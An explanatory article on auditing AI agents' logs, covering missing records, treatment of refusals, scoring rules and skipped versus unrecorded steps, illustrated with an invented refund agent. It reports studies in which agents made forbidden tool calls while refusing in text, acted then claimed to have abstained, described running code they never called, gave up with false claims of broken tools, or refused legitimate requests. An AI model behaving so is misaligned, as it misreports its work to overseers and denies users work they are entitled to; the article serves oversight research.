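# How trajectory audits of AI agents should treat refusals, gaps and skipped steps

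## What an agent's record contains and what can be absent

A trajectory audit examines the step-by-step records of an AI agent's work to find out whether the agent kept to its rules and whether its conduct is gradually changing, which auditors call drift. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads the situation, chooses an action such as a database query or a payment, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. It does this "with limited human input" (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*), so somebody usually has to check afterwards what it did.

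A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its trajectory is the ordered steps of the run (messages, tool calls, tool results and changes of state, such as a new account balance). The record is the part of the trajectory that the logging software kept, which may not be all of it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) marks this distinction by writing τ for the run and Log(τ) for what the assessor receives. It also separates calls the agent proposes from calls the system executes, because a gate between the two may block a call. A proposed payment in a log therefore does not by itself show that the payment was made.

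In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and the agent must get a human supervisor's approval before paying any refund above $100. In an ordinary run, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, asks for approval, receives it, calls the payment tool and writes back to the customer. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent pays a refund above $100 without approval.

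Many logging systems would store such a run as a set of spans. *A²E* (2026) adopts a model for its auditing engine in which each span represents one operation and has a start time, an end time, a status and some context. The top span represents the whole run, and the spans beneath it represent operations such as model calls and tool calls, each with a link to the operation that led to it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical execution has tens to a few hundred spans, and that one representative run of a database assistant had 64. In the refund case, the approval would be one span and the payment another, and the auditor would check that the approval came first.

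Logs often lack the fields that such a check needs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Published collections of agent runs can contain even less. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal rules on existing collections that had no timestamps, so rules about elapsed time could be tested only on logs written for the study. The paper also counted recorded approvals. To see whether approvals are simply hard to record, it repeated the count on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent changes anything. It found 1,039 confirmations in 1,980 τ-bench trajectories, far more than in the other collections.

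Evaluators read agents' records because a pass or a fail does not show how the agent got there. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe how to use logs to check whether a test worked as intended. Companies that deploy agents read the records because they have to answer for what the agents do. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the case of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that the email gave away confidential information. The company must then establish what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues think that in most deployed systems nobody could do so with confidence. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 74% of companies expected to make at least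 moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature governance model for them.

Thousands of trajectories are too many to read by hand, so most audits use a judge, a program (often a language model) that evaluates a record. A judge that runs while the agent is still working is called a monitor.

### Five kinds of absence

In a refusal, the agent declines a task or step it was asked to do, for example by telling a customer that it will not process a refund. The log records the refusal, but reviewers can still miss it. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks, they found that agents had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" caught only some of these cases, because different models refuse in different language. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish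 hard refusals, in which the model declines outright, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. A related event is an abstention, in which the agent withholds an answer or action because it lacks knowledge, information or authority.

A run can end early because the payment service times out, the process crashes, or the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost. The record then stops, though it may be accurate up to that point. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing agents' behaviour from partial logs, calls this truncation. The last entry may not be the last thing the agent did. If the refund agent called the payment tool and the process crashed a moment later, money may have moved with no trace in the log.

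In a gap, the run continues but part of it has no usable record. The auditor sees the refund agent look up the order and then sees the message "your refund is on its way", with nothing in between. Huang and colleagues call the loss of such steps erasure. A gap can also contain an entry that doesn't help the auditor. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

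The refund record may also look continuous, with a payment and no approval before it. A required step missing from the log may be a skipped step, which the agent never took, or an unrecorded step, which it took without the log capturing it. For example, the supervisor may have approved the refund in a chat window that the logger did not cover. Nian and colleagues propose a measure of how much of a run's structure a log covers, but concede that this measure alone cannot distinguish "did not occur" from "occurred but was not recorded". They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

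Finally, the agent's record may be complete but the verdict missing, because the judge timed out or replied in a form that the auditing software cannot read. In other cases, no judge could decide because the record lacks the necessary information. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against a record: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that one omitted field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if the refund log has no field for the amount, nobody can tell from it which refunds needed approval.

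### How steps go missing

Most of these losses have ordinary causes. Storage costs money, so operators of large systems keep only a sample of their logs. *Sampling*, a guide from the widely used open-source logging project OpenTelemetry, describes two main methods. Head sampling decides at the start of a run, typically from its ID, and might keep 5% of all runs whole. Tail sampling decides once most or all of the run is over, so it can keep every run that contains an error. This suits engineers who want to know whether a system is healthy, but it suits an auditor less well, because an unapproved refund that goes through without an error counts as healthy traffic.

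Logging software often holds entries in memory and writes them out in batches, so a crash destroys the entries from the last moments before it, which are the ones an auditor would most like to see. Other entries are missing because the company deletes logs after a fixed period. There are decent reasons to delete logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to people who do not need them, and calls for retention rules and restricted access.

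The record of an agent's reasoning is especially likely to be incomplete. Some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, and operators may redact what they receive. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that infers plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but they note that this reasoning did not come from the agent.

Long runs can also leave gaps in the record. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a run outgrows the window, the scaffold (the software around the model) compacts it. In the usual procedure, as *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses, a language model replaces the original context with a summary, and the agent continues. If the logger stores only the current context, the record loses the original steps too. The summary can also leave out rules the agent was given. *Benchmarks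 Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction strategies with three leading models. On one programming benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the task's rules against cheating, on average, and later summaries dropped more. In real coding sessions, compaction lost instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as specifications of what to build. In a long conversation about a refund, compaction might therefore remove both steps from the record and the $100 rule from the agent's context.

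Other steps happen where the logger cannot record them. Wang and colleagues found that most logging runs inside the agent's own software, while a smaller group of tools records activity from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. Outside logging captures activity that inside logging misses but gives less information about which agent did what and why, and few tools combine the two. When agents from several vendors work together, each vendor may hold only its own part of the trace. Nian and colleagues observe that even within one system, logs often lack retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. In their email case, the agent might have tried to send a different message, been blocked, changed the text and obtained a person's approval. If the log held only the database query and the final email, this would look like a routine run.

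Developers also design many logs for debugging, and a log that is complete for that purpose can still lack information an auditor needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that records only that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. An auditor cannot determine from that log whether a human was able to intervene, because that depends on who had the authority to override the agent and how much time they had. An agent may also influence what is recorded about it.

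### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

Whether missing records matter depends on why they are missing. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a trial in which the treatment only makes sick people sicker. The sickest treated patients then drop out. Anyone who analyses only the remaining patients will find fewer sick people among the treated and conclude that the treatment works.

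The standard vocabulary for this problem goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the missing data. For an audit, let Y be 1 if the agent broke the rule in a run and 0 otherwise. Let X be everything the auditor knows about every run, complete or not, such as the date and the amount requested. Let R be 1 if the record is good enough to determine Y and 0 otherwise. The question is what the probability that Y is missing, P(R = 0), depends on.

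Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if it depends on nothing in the data:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0)

Head sampling is an example of data missing completely at random (MCAR). If the logger keeps 5% of runs according to a random identification number, the runs it drops are no better or worse than the ones it keeps. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the everyday example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out.

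Data are missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, if the probability may vary with what the auditor knows but, given that, not with the missing value:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X)

Suppose a tail sampler keeps every run with an error and a random one in twenty of the rest. The chance that a run is dropped then depends only on whether it had an error, and the auditor knows that dropped runs had none. Among runs without errors, those with a violation are as likely to be dropped as those without. But runs with errors are heavily overrepresented in the surviving records, so the auditor still has to account for that.

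Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability depends on the missing value even after the auditor has allowed for X:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 0 | X)

The payment tool might pay an unapproved refund and then fail because the approval number is blank. If that failure crashes the agent before the log is saved, the violation causes the loss of its own record. Van Buuren gives a similar example, in which a scale fails more often for heavier objects.

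Definitions of these terms vary more than textbooks suggest. According to Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR, and its definition of MAR covered only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, which Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call "missing always at random". An auditor who repeats the same procedure on new runs every week needs this stricter condition to justify claims about how an estimate behaves over repeated samples.

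MAR also depends on which variables the auditor has. If logging fails more often in long conversations, and the agent also breaks the rule more often in them, the data can be MAR if the log keeps the length of every conversation and MNAR if it does not. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that analysts justify MAR by reasoning about such causes. For the refund agent, the auditor would ask whether a violation can itself make the record fail, and whether anything unrecorded, perhaps a strangely worded customer message, can cause both. The paper also shows that adding a fully recorded variable can introduce bias when that variable is merely correlated with the others and causes neither the outcome nor its absence.

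Testing the data can sometimes rule out MCAR. For example, if one server loses 8% of its records and another 1%, and chance cannot explain the difference, the losses are not completely random. No such test can separate MAR from MNAR. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The MAR model keeps everything the MNAR model implies about the observed values and replaces only its predictions for the missing ones, which no observation can contradict.

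In a hypothetical set of 100 similar runs, 80 have full records, 8 of which show violations, and 20 have no usable record. The true violation rate could be 10%, if 10 runs broke the rule and every run had a 20% chance of losing its record. It could also be 28%, if 28 runs broke the rule, 20 of those lost their records, and no compliant run did. Both explanations predict 8 recorded violations, 72 clean records and 20 missing ones.

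*Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) warns that one can "never fully rule out MNAR" (data missing not at random), and that a good fit is no reason to prefer one MNAR model to another. It recommends a sensitivity analysis, which varies the untestable assumptions to see how far the conclusions move. Information from outside the log can help more. Poole and Mackworth advise finding out why the data are missing, and for a refund agent, an auditor might start with the payment provider's ledger.

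### The refund agent's first week

In week 1 the shop's agent handles 1,000 runs in which a customer asks for a refund above $100. The auditor sorts them by the state of their records.

| Runs | State of the record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Full | 18 violations: a refund above $100 without prior approval |
| 40 | Full | The agent refused, and no refund took place |
| 30 | Steps missing after a crash | Whether the agent broke the rule is unknown |
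| 30 | Steps missing in a gap | Whether the agent broke the rule is unknown |

The auditor does not know what caused the crashes and gaps, or whether violations made them more likely. The week's violation rate, and any comparison with later weeks, therefore depends on how the auditor treats the 100 runs outside the first row.

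## How to count refusals and abstentions

In week 1 the refund agent declined 40 requests, and the logs of those runs are complete. But a script that searches each log for a payment and its approval will find neither, and may label the run "no data", as it does for crashed runs.

Statisticians who work on drug trials have made a similar mistake, and the guideline that addresses it is a good model for audits. It is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The guideline distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and changes what a later measurement means, or whether it can exist at all. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, add a second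 drug or die. The glossary in the edition published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines missing data as values that would have been useful for the question at hand but were not collected. In slides on how the guideline came about, Bretz (2025) gives the example of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, where the manufacturer and the regulator had not recognised that some of the "missing data" were not in fact missing.

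A refusal is usually an intercurrent event. If an agent refuses to make a payment, for example, the payment is absent because the agent decided against it, and that decision is part of the conduct under audit.

Whether anything is missing still depends on the question being asked. In a drug trial, measurements taken after a patient stops the drug matter if the analyst wants to know how patients fare whether or not they stop, but not if the analyst only wants to know how they fare while taking it. Similarly, if the refund agent declines a request and passes the customer to a human colleague, no data are missing for an audit of the agent alone. An audit of the whole refund service must also check whether the colleague followed the approval rule, and that value is missing if the log does not cover the colleague.

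A label such as "timeout" or "no output" in an agent's log may hide a refusal. Similarly, ICH observes that "loss to follow-up" in a trial record may mean that the patient gave up on a drug that wasn't working. A run that crashed at step 20 may also contain a refusal at step 12, just as a patient who leaves a trial may have stopped taking the drug weeks earlier.

### Five strategies

E9(R1) describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events. Each one answers a different question, and ICH wants the analyst to decide on the question before choosing data or methods. The guideline uses the term "estimand" for the precise description of what the analyst wants to estimate.

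The table applies the five strategies to refusals in three kinds of audit. An audit of ability tests whether the agent can do the task. In the refund case, an audit of rule-keeping tests whether the agent pays without approval. An audit of willingness to do harm tests whether the agent carries out requests it should decline, such as sending a refund to a stolen card.

| Strategy | Ability | Rule-keeping | Willingness to do harm |
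|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: take the outcome as it stands, whether or not the agent refused | The task is not done | No violation, unless the agent broke the rule anyway | Harm if the harmful action took place at any point |
| Composite: make the refusal part of the outcome | Failure | A bad result if the request was legitimate | A good result, with partial compliance scored in between |
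| Hypothetical: estimate what would have happened without the refusal | What the agent can do when it tries | Violations if the agent had gone ahead | Seldom useful, because it removes the behaviour under study |
| While on treatment: count only what came before the refusal | Progress up to that point | Violations up to that point | Harmful steps up to that point |
| Principal stratum: keep only tasks that the agent would not refuse | Success on tasks it takes on | Violation rate on tasks it takes on | Severity of the harm on requests it accepts |

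Most audits of rule-keeping should use treatment policy for their main figure, because it doesn't require guessing what the agent would otherwise have done. Among the 940 runs with full records in week 1, it gives 18 violations, or 1.9%. However, an agent that declines every request would have a violation rate of 0%. For the same problem in trials, ICH suggests reporting how often the event occurred next to the main result, for instance a symptom score together with the share of patients who took extra medication. The refund auditor would report the refusal rate, 40 in 940 or 4.3%, beside the violation rate. Treatment policy also fails where the outcome cannot exist. An auditor cannot check whether the agent calculated the right refund if it never calculated one, just as a trial cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who has died.

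The composite strategy requires a reviewer to judge whether each refusal was correct. Suppose 25 of the 40 were correct because the return period had expired, and 15 were mistakes. If a run counts as bad when it contains a violation or a mistaken refusal, 33 of 940 runs (3.5%) were bad. A manager who wants to know whether the agent does its job may prefer this number, but it measures safety poorly because it gives an annoyed customer the same weight as an unapproved payment. ICH raises the same concern about trials. It says a failure's score should reflect its severity, and that death may deserve a different score from stopping a drug because of side effects.

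Evaluators of dangerous abilities often need the hypothetical strategy. Dubois and colleagues found that refusals were behind low scores on cybersecurity tasks. Those scores described how the agents had behaved, but understated what the models could do for someone who got around the refusals. ICH requires the analyst to spell out the scenario, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. "If the agent had not refused" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the user phrased the request less alarmingly, that the developer removed the safety training, or that the customer supplied a missing receipt. Unlike a patient, an agent can attempt the same task again, so the auditor can often create the chosen scenario and observe the result.

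Where rerunning isn't possible, the auditor can borrow outcomes from similar runs. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that receive incomplete instructions, does this for runs in which the agent asks for clarification. Let C be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, let Y be the observed outcome, and let F be the average outcome of three runs of the same task, with the same model and software, in which the instructions were complete. The adjusted outcome is

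Y_clar = (1 − C) × Y + C × F

A run in which the agent asks no question keeps its own result, and a run in which it asks one receives the average result expected under full instructions. This assumes that the question was good and that the answer supplied everything the agent lacked. Results from another benchmark suggest that this can be generous. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On its information tasks, agents that asked about an unsaid requirement went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases, but they met the same requirements 61% of the time when working from the original request. On tasks that required actions, the agents did better after asking and met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases.

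The while-on-treatment strategy helps with agents that refuse late. If the refund agent pays $150 without approval and then declines to pay a further $200, the run contains both a violation and a refusal, and the violation counts. The auditor also has to report when refusals happen. An agent that stops at step 3 has fewer chances to break a rule than one that stops at step 30, so a new version can show fewer violations only because its runs are shorter. ICH likewise asks for the distribution of times to the event in trials.

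Principal strata matter most when the auditor compares two versions of an agent. In an invented test of 100 tasks, 20 are tricky. The old version attempts all 100 and breaks the rule in 10 of the tricky ones. The new version refuses 16 of the tricky tasks, attempts the other 84 and breaks the rule in 2. Suppose the old version also broke the rule in 2 of those 84. Then the new version is no more careful when it acts, even though the violation rate among attempted tasks fell from 10% to 2.4%. Under treatment policy, the rate across all 100 tasks falls from 10% to 2%, which is a real improvement for anyone worried about violations, and the comparison on shared tasks shows that all of it came from refusing.

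ICH warns against comparing only the subjects in each group who did not have the event, because these subjects may differ between groups. Trial statisticians can rarely avoid strong assumptions in such comparisons, since each patient usually receives only one treatment and nobody sees how that patient would have reacted to the other. An auditor can give both versions of an agent the same task. An agent may refuse a task once and accept it the next time, so several attempts per task give a better idea of which tasks belong in the comparison.

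### Checking that the agent really refused

All of these counts assume that the agent declined in fact as well as in words. GAP, a benchmark that gives harmful requests to agents with tools, can be used to test that assumption because its published data label both the text of each reply and the tool calls that accompanied it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalysed those data without rerunning any agents. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6%) contained forbidden tool calls. In 997 of those, the agent visibly refused the request while making the call.

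The 20.6% is specific to the models and requests in GAP, and another agent could do much better or worse. But it is far too high for an auditor to clear a run just because the agent wrote that it could not help. The auditor has to check the tool calls first. For the refund agent, that means listing every call that could change something, such as a payment or an email, and checking whether the system executed or blocked it. A blocked payment did no harm, but the attempt still counts in an audit of willingness.

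The auditor should next establish the order of events. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, makes this easier by sorting tools into lookup tools, which only read information, verify tools, which check a condition, and commit tools, which change something. An agent that refuses after five lookups has usually done no harm, but a refusal after a commit may come too late, so the auditor has to read what the commit did. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

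Liu and colleagues compare what the agent did with what it told the user, across all the runs in which it should have abstained. In 59.9% of them the agent abstained properly, withholding the action and either explaining why or asking a question. In 19.7% it went ahead with the action. In 17.8% it withheld the action but never told the user, which the paper calls implicit abstention. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have abstained. Two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, did this in roughly one in ten of the runs on tasks that involved changing something. A judge that read only the final reply would have counted all 115 as abstentions. The benchmark's check of the tool calls caught 98 of them. The other 17 came from tasks that asked only for information, where the benchmark relies on the judge alone.

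An implicit abstention leaves no refusal in the text, so the run may look like a crash. An auditor checking whether the agent followed the rules can count the run as "no violation" if the record shows that it ended without a call to the payment tool. If the record stops before the run's end, the auditor doesn't know whether the agent called the tool later, so the run belongs with the truncated ones.

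A refusal may also be temporary. Dubois and colleagues built a scanner, a language-model judge with a written rubric, that puts each transcript into one of four classes:

- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- partial refusal, where it shows some reluctance but makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly declining
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

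Their scanner reads the whole transcript. They considered splitting transcripts into pieces, or stopping at the first refusal to save money, but decided against both because models can refuse at first and comply later. A scanner that stopped early would label such a run a refusal and miss the violation.

On 400 samples, the paper reports an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) and 99.0% accuracy across the four classes. Those figures deserve some caution, partly because a researcher on the project labelled the samples, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. While reviewing the results, the team also noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable or the computing environment was broken. It widened "indirect refusal" to include abandoned tasks, then checked the new definition against the same labelled set,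 which was no longer a fresh test.

The wider definition also requires auditors to look beyond the final message, because sometimes the environment really is broken. If the refund agent reports that the payment tool is down, the auditor should check what the tool returned. If it returned an error, the run is a technical failure. If the tool was working, or the agent never called it, the run is a refusal with a false excuse.

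The last thing to record is the agent's reason for declining. ICH advises recording the cause of an event when different causes call for different treatment, and *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a scheme that could be used in many logs. In its shopping-platform assistant, a coordinating agent passes requests to specialised agents, which are trained to give a reason when they abstain: the request is ambiguous, it lacks necessary information, the agent doesn't have the capability, or the request belongs with a different agent. An auditor would want to add a code for requests that the rules forbid, which is probably the most common reason to decline in the refund case.

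Reasons are harder to code than refusals are to spot. On 1,202 examples that people had labelled, single judges chose the right category 88% to 90% of the time. A four-judge consensus reached 93%, at about twenty times the cost of the cheapest judge. (A judge can also refuse to read a transcript, which leaves the verdict missing and says nothing about the agent.)

### Whether the agent should have declined

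Someone still has to decide which of the 40 refusals were right. The refusal rate doesn't show this, because an agent could reach 4.3% by declining exactly the requests it should or by declining at random. Liu and colleagues address this by building pairs of tasks that share a simulated environment and differ in one detail. The first task has nothing wrong with it, so the agent should act. The second changes the instruction, the environment or the tools in a way that gives the agent a reason to abstain. For example, a file's own details may describe it as the 2024 version while the official register lists 2025.

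An agent gets credit for a pair of tasks only if it acts in the first and abstains in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If an agent ignores the content of the tasks and acts on each with probability p, its chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The study tested 17 models on 263 pairs. Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and abstained correctly in 59.1% of those that called for abstention. The developers have since released stronger models, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. The pattern may last longer, because greater skill at the tasks did not come with greater restraint. Within a given model, success on one half of a pair had, on average, a very small negative correlation with success on the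 other. In two of the four model families tracked across generations, newer versions were better at acting and worse at abstaining.

Two models with nearly the same score can differ in how often they act and abstain correctly. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and abstained correctly 65.4% of the time. For Opus, the rates were 76.5% and 79.0%, and it was the only model that abstained better than it acted. A company worried about unapproved payments would choose Opus, while one worried about unanswered customers would choose Gemini.

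In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the run, 74% of the failing agents had already received it in a tool's output but carried on. The models abstained no more reliably when an error would change something in the world than when it would only spoil a report. The hardest category was conflicting evidence, with an average paired accuracy of 28%, and the easiest was a missing tool, with 67%. For the refund agent, this suggests that an auditor with little time should start with runs where two records disagree, such as when the order system shows an item as returned and the warehouse's records do not.

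ICH's warning about subsets applies to one of the study's measures. To separate restraint from general skill, Liu and colleagues also report how often a model abstains correctly on only the pairs where it completed the matching task. Models complete different tasks, so each model's figure covers a different set of pairs. The figure describes a single model well, but an auditor ranking two models should use the pairs where both completed the matching task.

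If an auditor asks an agent whether it would stop in a given situation, the answers will make the agent look more restrained than its runs do. *DelegationBench* (2026), which has 156 scenarios about when to act and when to ask, found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when doing the work than when judging a proposed action.

### What different scoring rules reward

Counting rules also affect how future agents behave, because developers train their models to do well on tests. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used leaderboard for models that call tools. In that test, a scripted user delivers its lines on a fixed schedule, and the scorer compares the results with one expected trajectory. If the model stops to ask for a missing detail, the script cannot answer, and the model gets no credit for asking. The benchmark already contains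 the data a better rule would need, because two of its four categories take an existing task and remove one piece of information, which leaves matched pairs with and without it. In 223 of these pairs, the call that depends on the missing piece changes the state of the simulated world. Tuning a model for the current score teaches it to guess in those cases.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a correct action earns 1 point, a wrong action costs c points, and asking or declining earns a points. If the agent's chance of acting correctly is p, acting earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Acting therefore pays better than abstaining whenever

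p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If a benchmark gives no credit for asking and no penalty for errors, as BFCL does, the threshold is zero and the agent should act on any chance of success. If asking still earns nothing but a wrong action loses 1 point, the agent should act only when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong action loses 9 points, which may be reasonable for an irreversible payment, the agent should be at least 90% sure. If asking earns as much as succeeding, the threshold is 1 and the best policy is to always ask instead of attempting the task.

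A scorer has to check what an agent asked before giving it credit for a question. In *PersonaCUABench*, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of the information tasks (23.0% and 11.8%). Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement.

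In *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), agents solved up to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, but as few as 4% when a few critical details were missing. They tended to fill the gaps with confident assumptions. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the benchmark penalises agents for asking unnecessary questions as well as for failing to ask necessary ones.

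School examiners have argued for decades about how to count unanswered questions. They distinguish omitted questions, which a student skips before answering later ones, from questions not reached, which come after the student's last answer. An omitted question resembles a step that an agent declines before carrying on, and a question not reached resembles the work left when a run hits its time limit. Examiners can score blanks as wrong, ignore them or model them.

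Scoring blank exam answers as wrong rewards guessing, though it is simple and often fair, because students mostly skip questions they can't answer. On a four-option question worth one point, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point more on average than a blank. Until 2016, the American SAT countered this by deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question, which brought the average gain from a blind guess to zero. An agent test also rewards guessing if it scores every refusal as a failure and doesn't penalize wrong actions more than refusals.

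Scoring a test only on the questions answered is kinder to slow, careful students and keeps a mathematics test from becoming a test of speed. But it also rewards students for skipping any question on which their chance of success is below their average. At the extreme, a student would answer only the easiest question. Similarly, an agent that knew its refusals would be left out of the denominator could lower its violation rate by refusing whatever looked difficult.

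A model of the blanks treats the tendency to skip as a trait of the student and estimates it together with ability. A blank from a student who often skips then counts differently from a blank from one who rarely does. This method uses the most information and gives the least obvious reward for guessing or skipping. However, it relies on an assumption about how skipping relates to ability, which the answers alone cannot fully test, and it produces a score that is hard to explain to the person who receives it. An auditor with thousands of runs might use such a model as a supplement, but its score would be hard to defend as the headline figure to a company that disputes the result.

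In 2015 PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, stopped counting questions that students didn't reach as wrong. It now treats them as never asked when it scores students, as it already did when it estimated how hard the questions were. Omitted questions still count as wrong. The change removed an advantage for students who filled in the remaining multiple-choice questions at random when time ran out.

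The effect on the results seems to have been modest. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) describes a reanalysis of the 2015 data under several alternative rules, including one on whether questions not reached count as wrong or are excluded. Almost all of the alternatives made very little difference to comparisons between countries. This is only mildly reassuring for agent audits, because AI developers have strong reason to adapt to a leaderboard's rules, while students receive no personal result from PISA and so have little reason to adapt to its rules.

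Agent audits can copy PISA's record-keeping more easily than its scoring. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) lists separately how often students omitted each question and how often they did not reach it, and flags a question for review if either rate exceeds 10%. In one example, students omitted a mathematics question about 27% of the time but failed to reach it only about 1% of the time, which suggests that the problem was the question and not the time limit. The computer version of the test also logs how long students spend on each question and in what order they work, so analysts can tell skipped questions from those students never reached. Timestamps on each step would let auditors make the same distinction for an agent.

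The auditor should choose a rule before opening the log. ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce the trial's credibility, and it asks for the number and timing of intercurrent events in each treatment group. For the refund agent, the groups are its successive versions. If a new version declines 100 requests a week where the old one declined 40, its violation rate may well fall, and the auditor can explain the drop only by counting refusals.

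## Telling a skipped step from an unrecorded one

When a refund log shows a $180 payment with no approval before it, the agent may have skipped the approval, or the logger may have failed to record it. The agent may also have been unable to request approval, because the approval system was offline or nobody had connected the agent to it.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If the agent skipped the approval, it broke the rule. If the approval exists outside the log, the agent complied and the shop needs better logging. If approval was impossible, the agent still broke the rule by paying, because it could have declined. The shop also has to repair its approval system, or the same thing will happen again.

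### Four checks, in order

The auditor starts by listing the steps the procedure requires. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists for 20 research tasks, written as yes-or-no questions about each step. The questions include whether the agent used a search tool to find a racing calendar and whether it added up the drivers' points with a code interpreter. A language-model judge read each whole trajectory and answered the questions, and its answers matched those of human annotators at least 94% of the time.

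Correct answers were a poor guide to whether agents had followed the steps. On the 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark, an agent running o3-mini answered six correctly and one running GPT-4.1-mini answered five, but the o3-mini agent scored 44% for following the procedure, against 70% for the other. On one of the new tasks, the o3-mini agent described a calculation as if it had run code, but it never called the interpreter. As with refusals, the auditor should therefore rely on the tool calls and their results rather than the agent's text. The study is small and its models date from 2025, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents.

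In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write procedures as formulas that a program can check without a judge. For example, G(search → F cite) means that a citation must come at some point after every search. They tested seven models on 12 types of procedure that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and every model had most trouble with the order of the calls. In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke the procedure and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Agents rarely repeated a blocked call, and five of the seven models followed the procedure better. A stricter setting ended the run after three breaches of the same rule. It was the worst of the three settings for four models, and it also leaves an auditor with more truncated runs.

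The auditor next looks for breaks in the record. If the logger numbers its events, a jump from 43 to 45 shows that one is missing. Taleb, Khoury and Hallé note in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions* that such a jump reveals how many events were lost but not what they were. Unbroken numbering doesn't prove that the record is complete, because an event that never reached the logger never received a number. Filtering can also hide events. Developers often assign severity levels to log messages unreliably, so an auditor who receives only the messages above a certain level may not receive an important one.

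A gap of several minutes in the timestamps before a payment suggests that the agent was waiting for something, while an approval one second after the request suggests that no person read it. Account balances can reveal a missing event. If the balance is $5,000 after one event and $4,820 before the next, $180 left the account in between.

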